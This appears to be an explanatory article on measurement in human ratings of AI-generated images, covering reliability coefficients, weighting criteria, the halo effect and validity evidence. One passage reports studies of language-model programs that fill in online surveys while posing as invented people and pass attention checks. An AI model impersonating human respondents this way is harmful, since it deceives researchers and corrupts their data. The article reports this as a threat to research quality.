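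Two tests avoid a plain sum. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a test of video generators, multiplies two scores after raising them to the powers 0.8 and 0.2, so a zero on either makes the result zero. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of world knowledge in images, has raters score overall satisfaction separately from 1 to 5. The instructions allow errors in core knowledge to outweigh an attractive picture when the task depends on facts, which no fixed set of weights can express. But each rater then decides how much each criterion counts, and readers can't see those decisions.

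### When a total is good enough

Adding the criteria into one score can reasonably be defended because people who choose a generator need to rank the options, and single numbers are easy to compare. Avila and colleagues cite the view that formative criteria should have equal weights unless theory suggests otherwise. Equal weights also make it harder for a team to favour its own generator through its choice of weights.

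The choice of weights often has little effect on the ranking. *GUI-GenBench* (2026), which tests whether image models can imitate working app screens, compared equal weights on five criteria with weights of 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The two rankings of 12 models had a correlation of 0.979, and the top eight models kept their order. The choice of automatic judge mattered much more, since one model's score ranged from 69 to 92 depending on the judge.

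*ReFigBench* (2026), on redrawing scientific figures as editable slides, ranked ten systems using twelve sets of criterion weights. The correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.95, and only systems within 2.5 points of each other changed places.

Language-model benchmarks are a counterexample. In *BenchScope* (2026), moderate random changes to the weights of six tests changed which model ranked first 19% of the time. The model that ranked first with equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on the mathematics test. Near-ties are much more likely among thousands of models than among a dozen image generators, which probably explains part of the difference.

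Anyone with the separate scores can run this test, and for two generators it takes one line of algebra. With English prompts in *TextCanvasBench*, Z-Image-Turbo trails Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo by 3.00 points on layout and style and leads it by an average of 2.10 on the other three criteria. If layout has a weight of v and the others share the rest equally, Z-Image-Turbo's lead is

2.10 × (1 − v) − 3.00 × v

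which is zero at v = 2.10/5.10 = 0.41. The same calculation for other neighbours in the ranking gives:

| Higher total | Lower total | They swap if layout's weight exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | Nano-Banana-Pro | never |
| Nano-Banana-Pro | Seedream-5.0-Pro | 82% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo | 41% |
| GLM-Image | Qwen-Image | 38% |
| FLUX.1 | SD3.5 Large | never |

GPT-Image-2 leads on all four criteria, so it ranks first under any set of positive weights. But a poster designer could easily give layout 40% of the weight, and would then rank Qwen-Image above GLM-Image. A researcher should first decide which weights someone could reasonably defend, then report which pairs of models change order within that range. Repeating the calculation on resampled prompts is also worthwhile, because a narrow lead may depend on the prompts as well as the weights.

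A ranking that stays the same however the criteria are weighted doesn't show whether an image is good enough to use. In the hand-surgery study, DALL·E had the highest score on every criterion, so it would rank first with any weights. But a rule that rejected any image with fabricated anatomy would have rejected at least 247 of its 250 images.

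## Whether high consistency shows that the scale is valid

Researchers sometimes infer directly from a high reliability coefficient that their criteria are valid. In *A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), four reviewers, including doctors, rated 736 images of head anatomy from Midjourney, DALL·E 3, Gemini and Stable Diffusion. They scored each image from 1 to 5 on anatomical detail, aesthetic quality, usability and cost-effectiveness. The ICC was 0.858, and the researchers wrote that this consistency "supports the validity of the study's evaluation criteria and methodology".

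The ICC of 0.858 is the reliability of the average of four reviewers' ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula in reverse gives 0.858/(4 − 3 × 0.858), or about 0.60, for a single reviewer. Haider and colleagues also took the ICC as a sign that other reviewers would reach similar results, but they used a two-way mixed model, which treats these four reviewers as the only ones of interest.

Even a perfect ICC from a thousand reviewers wouldn't rule out an error they all share. Haider and colleagues' reviewers all compared the images with the same two anatomical atlases. If a feature is normal in living people but missing from both atlases, all four reviewers could mark down an image that includes it.

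The cost-effectiveness scores show that reviewers can agree without knowing much about what they are rating. The reviewers had to estimate how many revisions an image would need and how long a professional artist would take to make them. Although they could only guess at the artist's time, they agreed almost as well on cost-effectiveness (0.836) as on anatomical detail (0.852), which they could see in the image. Each generator's average for cost-effectiveness was also within 0.09 points of its average for usability, so the reviewers may have answered both questions with one opinion.

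### Measurements against an atlas

In the study by Haider and colleagues, two people also measured the proportions of the faces and skulls in the images, and the team compared the averages with measurements from an atlas. The facial index is the height of the face as a percentage of its width, and the upper facial index uses the height of the upper face instead. The convexity angle describes the profile. The cephalic index is the width of the head as a percentage of its length, seen from above.

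| | Reviewers' score for anatomical detail | Facial index | Upper facial index | Convexity angle | Cephalic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | – | 86.22 | 48.40 | 170.96 | 80.00 |
| DALL·E 3 | 2.79 | 90.38 | 47.77 | 171.00 | 80.86 |
| Midjourney v6.0 | 2.63 | 86.63 | 47.65 | 173.40 | 84.33 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 2.28 | – | – | – | 90.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 1.33 | 93.37 | 52.96 | 176.10 | 75.89 |

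On the first three measurements, Stable Diffusion was furthest from the atlas, which fits its low score. The cephalic index doesn't fit the scores as well. Stable Diffusion missed the atlas value by 4.1 points, Midjourney by 4.3 and Gemini by 10.6, but the reviewers scored Midjourney's anatomy twice as high as Stable Diffusion's.

This doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, because they also judged nerves, muscles and blood vessels, which these four numbers leave out. Real heads vary in shape, so a distance from one atlas isn't always an error. An average can also be close to the atlas because some heads are too wide and others too narrow. But the measurements could have conflicted with the reviewers' scores, and in one case they partly did. The ICC couldn't have, because Haider and colleagues calculated it only from those scores.

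### One opinion behind every answer

The halo effect is the best-known way that ratings can be consistent without measuring the intended qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were correlated far more strongly than seemed plausible.

Suppose raters score images on four unrelated attributes, and 60% of the variance in every answer comes from how much the rater likes the picture overall. Each pair of items then correlates at 0.6, and Cronbach's alpha is 4 × 0.6/(1 + 3 × 0.6) = 0.86. If raters like different pictures, their agreement will be low, and a researcher who checks it may notice the problem. If nearly everyone likes a glossy finish, agreement will also be high.

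Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, come close to testing this directly. In their first experiment, 119 people rated 28 pictures from 1 to 7 on eight attributes: how bright, colourful, complex, emotional, skilful, inspiring, expensive and likable they were. Each person saw 14 pictures labelled as human-made and 14 labelled as AI-made. The labels were assigned at random, regardless of who had really made the picture.

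The eight answers were closely correlated, even though they covered attributes as different as brightness and price. How closely is unclear, because the paper gives Cronbach's alpha for this one experiment as 0.97 in the running text, 0.95 in a table and 0.88 in the methods section. These values imply average correlations between attributes of about 0.80, 0.70 and 0.48. They may come from different layouts of the same ratings, for example with and without averaging each person's answers over the pictures.

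The AI label lowered the ratings on all eight attributes:

| Attribute | Change with the AI label (points out of 7) | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | −0.45 | 0.57 |
| Skilful | −0.30 | 0.48 |
| Complex | −0.18 | 0.36 |
| Colourful | −0.12 | 0.30 |
| Emotional | −0.12 | 0.27 |
| Likable | −0.12 | 0.25 |
| Inspiring | −0.09 | 0.22 |
| Bright | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| All eight | −0.18 | 0.51 |

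Cohen's d here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual people's changes. The fall in price may be rational, since a buyer could reasonably expect to pay less for a picture that a program made. The fall in rated brightness can't be rational, because the label doesn't change the image. That fall is small, but it occurs in a score that a researcher would have called highly reliable.

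Two later experiments did not fully reproduce this result. In Experiment 2, 415 people rated the same pictures, but each saw only one kind of label. The AI label still made pictures seem less expensive and less skilful, but its effects on attributes such as colour and complexity were no longer significant. Experiment 3 found no effect on colour or complexity either. Horton and colleagues think that seeing both labels back to back exaggerated the bias in the first experiment. Some people may also have guessed what the experiment was about and answered accordingly.

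Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 in Experiment 2, even though the label changed the ratings of some attributes a lot and others hardly at all. So a high alpha wasn't evidence that a given change would affect all the items in the same way, and averaging them would have mixed a judgement about the market with a judgement about colour.

### Questions that mean nothing

In 2017 the psychometrician Andrew Maul tested how bad a questionnaire could be and still pass the usual checks. He took an established scale about whether people can change their intelligence, replaced "intelligence" with the invented word "gavagai", and asked 400 people whether they agreed with statements such as "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) reports that Cronbach's alpha was 0.91 and that the scores correlated at 0.41 with the real intelligence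 scale. Maul then used statements in meaningless mock Latin, and finally items consisting only of a number and the answer options. Alpha was 0.96 both times, and a single factor accounted for more than 90% of the common variance.

Maul concluded that researchers should expect good-looking coefficients from survey answers by default and shouldn't count them as evidence of validity. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, partly disagreed, pointing out that Maul's items were almost perfectly interchangeable. If each person decides privately what "gavagai" means and sticks to it, their answers will be consistent, even though no two people may have answered the same question. Rhemtulla and colleagues expected answers to be much less consistent across statements with truly different content.

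Arias et al. tested both ideas. They repeated the gavagai experiment with 610 people, got an alpha of 0.92, and then asked what the word had meant to them:

| What "gavagai" meant | People | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with the intelligence scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

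Most of the consistency came from people who had supplied their own meaning. In a second experiment, 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for seven real adjectives about being outgoing, and a one-factor model fitted the invented words better than the real ones. Closer analysis suggested that there was no common factor. People instead fell into three groups, who mostly chose the middle of the scale, mostly disagreed, or answered more or less at random. Rhemtulla and colleagues were also right about varied content, because seven real statements on unrelated subjects showed no factor structure.

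Raters can also interpret a real word like "photorealism" differently. One may take it to mean as crisp as an advertisement, and another as imperfect as a phone snapshot. Each will still answer four photorealism items consistently. Image researchers have an advantage over Maul because several people rate the same picture, so differences in interpretation lower the agreement between raters. However, agreement between raters won't reveal a misreading that most of them share.

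The wording of questions can also determine much of the result before anyone answers. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) gives the extreme example that anyone who agrees with "Today is Monday" will agree with "Tomorrow is Tuesday". The researchers used text-analysis programs to estimate how similar in meaning the statements in several workplace surveys were. Similarity explained 60% to 86% of the variance in the pattern of people's answers, except in a personality test. The exception makes sense because people who write personality tests sometimes avoid near-synonyms on purpose.

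If this carries over to image questionnaires, a factor analysis that recovers the groups of statements a team wrote may mostly reflect how the team worded them. That could partly explain why *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* found the three factors that Aziz and colleagues had intended. But wording can't explain why photographs ranked first on photorealism and only fourth on quality, since the statements were the same for every picture.

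### Raters who don't look at the picture

Careless raters can make unrelated items look like a scale. Suppose four items are uncorrelated among careful raters, but a third of all raters click the same number four times. If those numbers vary as much as the careful raters' answers do, every pair of items correlates at 0.33 and Cronbach's alpha is 4 × 0.33/(1 + 3 × 0.33), or about 0.67. The careless raters also lower agreement on each image, because their answers don't depend on the image. A high alpha with low agreement is a reason to look for carelessness, although differences in personal taste produce the same combination.

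Raters who can't read the prompt are a related problem. Otani and colleagues and Horton and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk, where Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, has studied the worst accounts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, 96% of the respondents using these accounts gave objects their Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine, and video interviews confirmed that they were people, many with little English. Someone who can't follow a long English prompt can't judge whether a picture matches it, and would probably answer from a general impression.

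Language models are a newer source of consistent answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in online surveys as an invented person and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Its answers to three psychological scales had Cronbach's alphas of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.49. The lowest was for a scale measuring a wish for chaos. Westwood attributes this low alpha to the model never agreeing with two of the items, probably because of its safety training.

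Such programs are especially harmful to image ratings for two reasons. Westwood's program answers questions about a picture from a language model's written description of it, so if the description omits a sixth finger, the finger can't affect the rating. And if several accounts run the same model, their answers will probably be similar, which raises agreement between "raters" as well as consistency between items.

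How often this happens depends on where researchers recruit. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests that people taking the survey in person failed only 2.4% of the time. Across seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Those who failed rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than other respondents did (an average of 2.47 against 1.04), which shifted the average for the whole Mechanical Turk sample.

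Some researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing a few checks is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform that monitors its members. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. A study funded by Prolific, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The estimates may differ partly because some respondents who failed in Zhang and colleagues' study were people who pasted in text or looked up answers, but Mechanical Turk was by far the worst source in both studies.

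### When most people make the same mistake

Careful human raters can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) had 50,444 people judge on a public website whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The main set had 149 real photographs and 450 pictures from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After the researchers left out pictures that more than 90% of people got right, people were right about 76% of the time for the generated pictures and 74% for the photographs. However, for one of the real photographs, only 28% of people recognised that it was real.

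The researchers also varied how long people could look at the pictures. For one Stable Diffusion picture of a group of people, 27% of viewers correctly called it AI-generated after one second, and 70% did after 20 seconds. Two randomly chosen viewers would have given the same answer 61% of the time after one second (0.27² + 0.73²) and 58% after 20 seconds (0.70² + 0.30²). Agreement was almost the same when most people were wrong as when most were right, so a study in which everyone only glances at the pictures can have good agreement and still misjudge this one.

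The order of the pictures can also produce a shared error. In Horton and colleagues' fourth experiment, people rated the creativity of a painting labeled human-made. Its average rating was 4.62 when the previous painting was also labeled human-made and 4.85 when the previous painting was labeled AI-made. If a study showed every rater the pictures in the same order, this kind of shift would affect all raters alike and become part of the true score instead of the error. Randomizing the order for each rater turns most of the shift into noise.

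### What consistency is good for

None of this makes the coefficients useless, because unreliable scores can't be valid for much. In the model X = T + E, the error E has no correlation with anything, so a score can only correlate with some outside measure Y through its true part T:

correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability

The correlation between T and Y is at most 1, so the correlation between X and Y can't exceed the square root of the reliability. For a single reviewer in Haider and colleagues' study, with a reliability of 0.60, the limit is 0.77. For the average of all four reviewers, it is 0.93. If the reliability were 0.10, the limit would be 0.32, too low to show that the scores measured anatomy even if the reviewers were judging the right thing.

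Failing a consistency check is therefore stronger evidence against a scale than passing one is for it. Rhemtulla and colleagues add that the checks aren't meant to test whether a questionnaire has the right subject, and that they rely on researchers having written sensible questions about it. Researchers usually have to test, reword and drop items before a scale passes the checks, and Arias et al.'s unrelated statements are an example of a set that fails them.

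Haider and colleagues' ICC supports the more modest claim that the reviewers used the criteria in much the same way. If they had disagreed about every image, the atlas measurements would have been harder to interpret.

The square-root limit doesn't apply to Cronbach's alpha, which can be low for a formative index even when raters score every criterion accurately.

### Consistent but narrow

Raising a scale's consistency can even make the scale less valid. The American psychologist Jane Loevinger called this the attenuation paradox in 1954, because the formula above seems to imply that a more reliable test can only be better. Attenuation is the weakening of correlations by error.

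Suppose image quality is the average of four aspects: sharpness, colour, composition and freedom from defects, and any two of them correlate at 0.3. Each item measures one aspect, with a true variance of 0.7 and an error variance of 0.3. One team writes an item for each aspect, and another writes four items about sharpness. Items on the same aspect correlate at 0.7, and items on different aspects at 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

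| | One item on each aspect | Four items on sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Reliability (share of variance that would recur) | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Highest possible correlation with anything | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Actual correlation with image quality | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The sharpness scale has a much higher Cronbach's alpha than the broad scale and a somewhat higher reliability, but it is a much worse measure of image quality. The broad scale's correlation with image quality reaches its limit of 0.90 because all of the scale's repeatable variance reflects image quality. The sharpness scale could reach a correlation of up to 0.95, but with sharpness rather than image quality.

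A team can move gradually from the left column to the right one by repeatedly dropping the item that correlates least with the rest and replacing it with a paraphrase of one that fits, which raises alpha each time. Rhemtulla and colleagues cite the psychologist Raymond Cattell's term for the result, a "bloated specific", meaning a narrow topic that looks like a broad construct because the questionnaire asks about it many times. Aziz and colleagues took one step in this direction when they deleted their item on artifacts.

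The paradox has a second form with yes/no questions. If four such questions correlate perfectly, every rater answers yes to all of them or no to all of them. The only possible totals are then 0 and 4, so an image of middling quality must get one or the other. Questions that required different levels of quality for a yes would correlate less and separate the images better.

How much breadth a scale needs depends on the construct. If a researcher wants to measure sharpness, the right-hand column is the better scale. The paradox is a problem only when that scale is presented as a measure of "image quality".

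### Three accounts of validity

People who agree that consistency isn't enough still differ about what validity is. In an influential 1955 paper, Cronbach and the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed defining a construct by a network of predictions, because most psychological constructs have no outside standard to check against. A score for photorealism should be higher for photographs than for drawings, fall when a hand has six fingers, and predict whether people take a picture for a photograph. It shouldn't depend much on whether the rater likes dogs. Each prediction that comes true supports both the score and the idea behind it, and a failure could mean that either is wrong.

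Samuel Messick, who worked at the American testing organisation ETS, held that validity is a judgement about what people conclude from scores and do with them, so the evidence has to fit the use. High ratings for aesthetic quality may justify putting a Midjourney skull on a book cover, but they don't justify using it in an anatomy course. *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined* (2024), a commentary on Maul's experiments, makes the same point about surveys, noting that people also use factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha to justify instruments in applied settings such as school accountability.

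Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden offered a much simpler definition in 2004. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In a reply to Maul, Borsboom and two others distinguished a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that *some* attribute causes the differences in people's answers, which may well be true of the gavagai scores. The strong claim is that the attribute in the scale's name causes them, which can't be true of a gavagai scale.

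The definitions lead to different judgments of the same score. Suppose raters' marks for beauty accurately reflect how attractive most people find a face, and a company uses them to train a generator that then draws only thin, light-skinned people. Under the 2004 definition, the company has misused a valid measure. Messick would have considered the consequences when judging validity. The 2004 definition also fits poorly with an index such as the average of the marks on four criteria for text in images, because no single attribute causes all four marks.

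Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply the older work to AI evaluation in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They argue that AI researchers tend to go from a broad concept to an instrument without first defining exactly what they want to measure. "Photorealism" could mean that a picture resembles a photograph, that a camera could have taken it, or that viewers can't tell it from a real photograph. A perfectly rendered picture of a dragon would get different scores under these definitions.

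Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. For a photorealism score, a researcher would ask:

- whether the questions look reasonable (face validity)
- whether they cover the parts of the definition that matter (content)
- whether the scores resemble those from another good measure of photorealism (convergent)
- whether they differ enough from scores for something else, such as beauty (discriminant)
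- whether they confirm what people already know about photorealism (hypothesis)
- whether they predict something outside the questionnaire (predictive)
- what happens when people use them (consequential)

The list includes neither Cronbach's alpha nor rater agreement, but Wallach and colleagues do want pilot studies to uncover problems such as disagreement between raters.

### Evidence from outside the ratings

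Whichever account a researcher prefers, the most convincing evidence is something that could have come out differently if the score measured the wrong thing.

The easiest evidence of validity to get is a known difference between groups of images. A photorealism scale should put real photographs above generated pictures, as Visual Verity did. How demanding this test is depends on the groups chosen. Almost any scale would put a very weak generator last, including one that only measured liking. A harder test uses pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a photograph and the same photograph with the shadows reversed. Reversing the shadows should lower the photorealism score but not the colour score.

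Errors that anyone can check are better still. Haider and colleagues' reviewers noticed that many skulls didn't have 32 teeth, and a researcher can count teeth without judging the picture's quality. Researchers could then compare the count with the score for anatomical detail for each image, to see whether images with more errors get lower scores. Comparing averages for four generators, as Haider and colleagues did with the skull measurements, gives only four points for judging the relationship, and three for most of the measurements.

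Detection accuracy plays the same role for photorealism. Kamali and colleagues avoided questions such as "Is the image photorealistic?" because the answers are opinions and people may say what they think the researcher wants. They counted an image as more photorealistic the more often people failed to recognise it as AI-generated. Every answer is right or wrong, so a mistake that most people share lowers accuracy instead of raising agreement.

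The measure has weaknesses of its own. People may recognise a generated picture by its subject and not its appearance. A selfie with a bear, for example, is suspicious however realistic the fur looks. General suspicion also affects the results, since participants called 63% of pictures fake at the start, before they became less suspicious. Somebody who calls everything fake scores 100% on the generated pictures and 0% on the photographs, so researchers need both figures. In Kamali and colleagues' main experiment, people called 74% of the photographs and 24% of the generated pictures real, and the 50-point gap is a fairer measure than either number.

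The selection of images also affects the result. The researchers picked their 450 pictures from more than 3,000. When they generated 12 new pictures from the prompt for one of the 450, accuracy ranged from 42% for the most convincing to 83% for the least. A detection rate is therefore good evidence about a particular picture, but it is evidence about the generator only if nobody selected the best pictures beforehand.

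Randomly assigning labels to pictures, as Horton and colleagues did in their experiments, tests for influences that shouldn't affect the ratings. A team could show some of its raters the same pictures with different labels and measure how much the scores change. It should compare the likely size of that change with the differences it wants to interpret, not just test for statistical significance. A shift of 0.18 points hardly matters if two sources are 1.5 points apart, but it matters a great deal if they are 0.2 apart. In comparisons between generators, labels matter less when raters know that every picture is AI-generated, unless they recognise a generator's style.

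Finally, researchers can ask raters what they thought the questions meant, as Arias et al. did with "gavagai". Wolf notes in *Validity and Validation*, a dissertation on survey instruments, that researchers rarely present evidence of how respondents understood the questions and usually rely on factor analysis, regression and Cronbach's alpha. For photorealism, it would help almost as much to have raters go through the pictures again at the end of the session and guess which were photographs, then compare the guesses with the scores. The guessing has to come last because mentioning AI beforehand could change the ratings.

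## Which checks fit which rating study

The right check depends on how the researcher plans to use the scores. The table covers five common kinds of study. Each has a coefficient that is easy to calculate but measures something other than what the study needs.

| Study | Suitable check | Tempting mistake | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, many raters | ICC for the average of the raters, and for one rater | Reading Cronbach's alpha across a large panel as agreement | Another panel of this size, from the same pool, would score the images similarly |
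| Several near-equivalent questions | Coefficient omega or Cronbach's alpha for each subscale, plus the ICC of the subscale score | One Cronbach's alpha for the whole questionnaire | Averaging the questions within each subscale |
| Checklist of distinct criteria | Krippendorff's alpha or ICC for each criterion | Cronbach's alpha across the criteria | Reporting each criterion, but a total still needs weights that someone can defend |
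| Ranking of generators | Generalizability coefficient for generators, with intervals that resample prompts and raters | Agreement between raters on single images | The same order on new prompts of the same kind |
| Reference for an automatic metric | Reliability of the average ratings, and its square root | The metric's correlation with the ratings, with nothing to compare it to | A statement of how close the metric comes to the best possible correlation |

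Many studies belong in two rows. For example, a team that ranks generators on a four-question photorealism scale needs the checks in the second and fourth rows.

### The order of work

The most important decisions, such as who rates which images, are made before rating begins. If Ana and Ben rate only generator A's images, and Chloe and Dan rate only generator B's, a higher average for A could mean better images or more lenient raters, and no later analysis can separate the two. The simplest remedy is for each rater to score every generator's image for a given prompt, with different groups of raters for different prompts. Having everyone also rate a small common set of images, some of them twice, helps separate differences in taste from random variation in each rater's scores.

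*FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, has a sensible rating procedure. Raters study the definitions and practise on ten images that aren't part of the test. They don't see the generators' names, the automatic scores or one another's answers, and each rater gets the images in a different random order.

Researchers should look at the ratings before calculating any coefficient. Charting the answers by question and by rater is enough to find questions on which nearly every image gets a 5, and raters who always click the same number. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, examined 1,367 generated images that 25 people had rated. The images fell into two clusters on quality but not on authenticity, meaning how natural they looked. Raters also agreed more about images that looked fake than about convincing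 ones. A single reliability figure for the whole set therefore combines fake-looking images with convincing ones, which are harder to agree on and probably become more common as generators improve.

The researcher should then test how many constructs the questions measure, unless the questions are a checklist of criteria that don't have to correlate. Many teams keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which is the default in several statistics programs. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, review simulations in which this rule usually kept too many factors. They advise against relying on it alone and prefer parallel analysis, which compares each eigenvalue with the one that random numbers would produce for the same number of questions and cases.

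In *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery*, the third factor had an eigenvalue of 1.077. With 15 questions and 200 cases, random numbers give a third eigenvalue of about 1.3, so parallel analysis would probably have kept only two factors. That result wouldn't be conclusive, because the first factor's eigenvalue was 7.276 out of a total of 15, which left less for the other factors than random data would. Parallel analysis can therefore miss a real factor when the factors are strongly correlated. The eigenvalue by itself is weak evidence for the third factor, though Aziz and colleagues had planned for three factors, and photographs ranked very differently on photorealism and quality.

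The next checks are coefficient omega or Cronbach's alpha for each subscale, calculated with one row per image if the study compares images, and then the reliability of the raters. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) shows why the choice of rater coefficient matters. Four raters scored 148 sets of proposals from teams, and the raters' average marks ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because some raters were much stricter than others, but their scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Every rater scored every submission, so the differences in strictness cancelled out when the researchers compared teams. If each team had had its own rater, those differences would have distorted the comparison, and the alpha near zero would have been the relevant value.

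The last two steps are to calculate intervals and to look for evidence outside the ratings, such as errors that anyone can count or people's guesses about which images are photographs. A researcher has to plan for the outside evidence at the start, because raters can't pick out photographs if the study doesn't include any.

### Intervals that cover raters and images

The bootstrap estimates how much a coefficient from 30 images and five raters might have differed with other images or raters. A program samples the study's images with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples the raters in the same way, keeps the ratings that those raters gave those images, and recalculates the coefficient. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In a comparison of generators, the program should sample prompts instead of images,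 so that all the generators' images for a prompt stay together.

Many researchers resample only prompts or only raters. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani and colleagues resampled both, but in separate analyses, so neither range covers both kinds of uncertainty. They also give two minimums for a stable ranking, more than 100 prompts in one place and more than 500 samples in another. The number needed depends on how far apart the generators' ratings are. As a cautious rule for small studies, they suggest trusting only differences of more than 0.5 points.

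Drawing raters with replacement can inflate coefficients of agreement, because a rater who is drawn twice agrees perfectly with themselves. With five raters, any two draws are the same person a fifth of the time. The program should leave out comparisons of a rater with themselves, or the researcher can use the simulated intervals that ten Hove and colleagues recommend. Averages and rankings don't have this problem, although their intervals tend to be a little too wide.

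The bootstrap also can't make up for a very small panel. With three raters, resampling can produce only ten different samples, and on average one resample in nine contains the same rater three times.

### Where the 0.70 rule comes from

Researchers often call a reliability of 0.70 acceptable and cite *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by the American psychologist Jum Nunnally. Lance and colleagues went back to the 1978 edition and found that Nunnally had asked for more than this in most cases:

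- 0.70 in the early stages of research, to save time and energy
- 0.80 in basic research, which compares group averages or calculates correlations
- at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, when important decisions depend on a single score

The passage doesn't mention Cronbach's alpha or any other way of estimating reliability. In the 1967 edition, Nunnally had accepted 0.60 or even 0.50 for early research, so the well-known threshold was a judgement that changed between editions. The 1994 edition added a warning to "never switch to a less valid measure simply because it is more reliable".

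Lance and colleagues found 40 articles, published from 2000 to 2004 in 11 organizational research journals, that cited the book for the 0.70 cutoff. Only four concerned new scales or early research. Greco, O'Boyle and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Analysis of Coefficient Alpha*, describe 0.70 as the all-purpose test of reliability for nearly 40 years.

The rule has since spread to AI evaluation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models that score texts and images. It cites Nunnally for treating a judge's reliability as acceptable above 0.7, but calculates that reliability from a statistical model rather than a questionnaire.

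A fixed cutoff does stop researchers from choosing a convenient one after they have seen their results. But they can get the same protection by setting a threshold in advance, based on the decision they have to make. Suppose a designer takes two images at random and picks the one with the higher score. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, the chance of picking the better image is 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π:

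| Reliability | Chance of picking the better image |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.80 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 93% |

The 0.70 cutoff for reliability is arbitrary. An 18% error rate may be acceptable when choosing a blog illustration but not when choosing a medical one.

A developer who compares generators can use much less reliable scores for single images. Suppose one generator's image scores have a variance of 1, half of it error, and the errors are independent across images. The average over 500 images then has a standard error of 0.045. Either perfect raters or twice as many images would lower it to 0.032.

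### When a value is too high

The highest acceptable Cronbach's alpha also depends on the study. *Development and validation of the Value-Expectancy STEM Assessment Scale* describes two views, one that sets the upper limit at 0.95 and one that sets it at 0.90. The researchers used the lower limit, so when a group of 14 questions reached 0.95, they checked all 14 for redundancy.

Their coefficient of 0.95 implies an average correlation of only about 0.58 between questions. Visual Verity's four alignment items have the same coefficient but an average correlation of about 0.83, which is a much stronger sign that the items paraphrase one another. The average correlation is therefore a better guide to redundancy than the coefficient.

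The upper limit on internal consistency doesn't apply to agreement between raters. An ICC of 0.98 for the average of a large panel may mean that the researchers paid for more raters than they needed, but extra raters don't narrow the construct the way repeated questions do.

### How high a metric's correlation can go

The square-root limit on correlations also applies when researchers test an automatic metric by correlating its scores with the average human ratings. Even a metric that gave every image its true score could reach only

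ceiling = √reliability of the average ratings

In the invented example with four questions, the reliability was 0.51 with one rater per image and 0.81 with five. The ceilings on a metric's correlation with the ratings are therefore 0.72 and 0.90. (The first comes from the unrounded reliability, 0.513.) A metric that correlates at 0.65 with one rater's scores is at 91% of its ceiling. The same metric should correlate at about 0.82 with the average of five raters' scores.

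The ceiling rises quickly with the first few raters. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe places look to pedestrians, the ceiling was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

A common mistake is to leave out the square root when calculating the ceiling for an AI model's score. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a study of the emotions that pictures evoke, uses the correlation between two halves of the raters as the ceiling. For ratings of how exciting one set of pictures was, that correlation was 0.69. The Spearman–Brown rule gives a reliability of 0.82 for all the raters together, and the square root of that is 0.90. Using 0.69 instead of 0.90 as the ceiling makes a model look closer to the best possible result than it is.

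Uneven numbers of ratings cause another error. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the ceiling without assuming that every item has the same number of raters or the same amount of disagreement:

ceiling = √(1 − average of (sᵢ²/mᵢ) / variance of the image averages)

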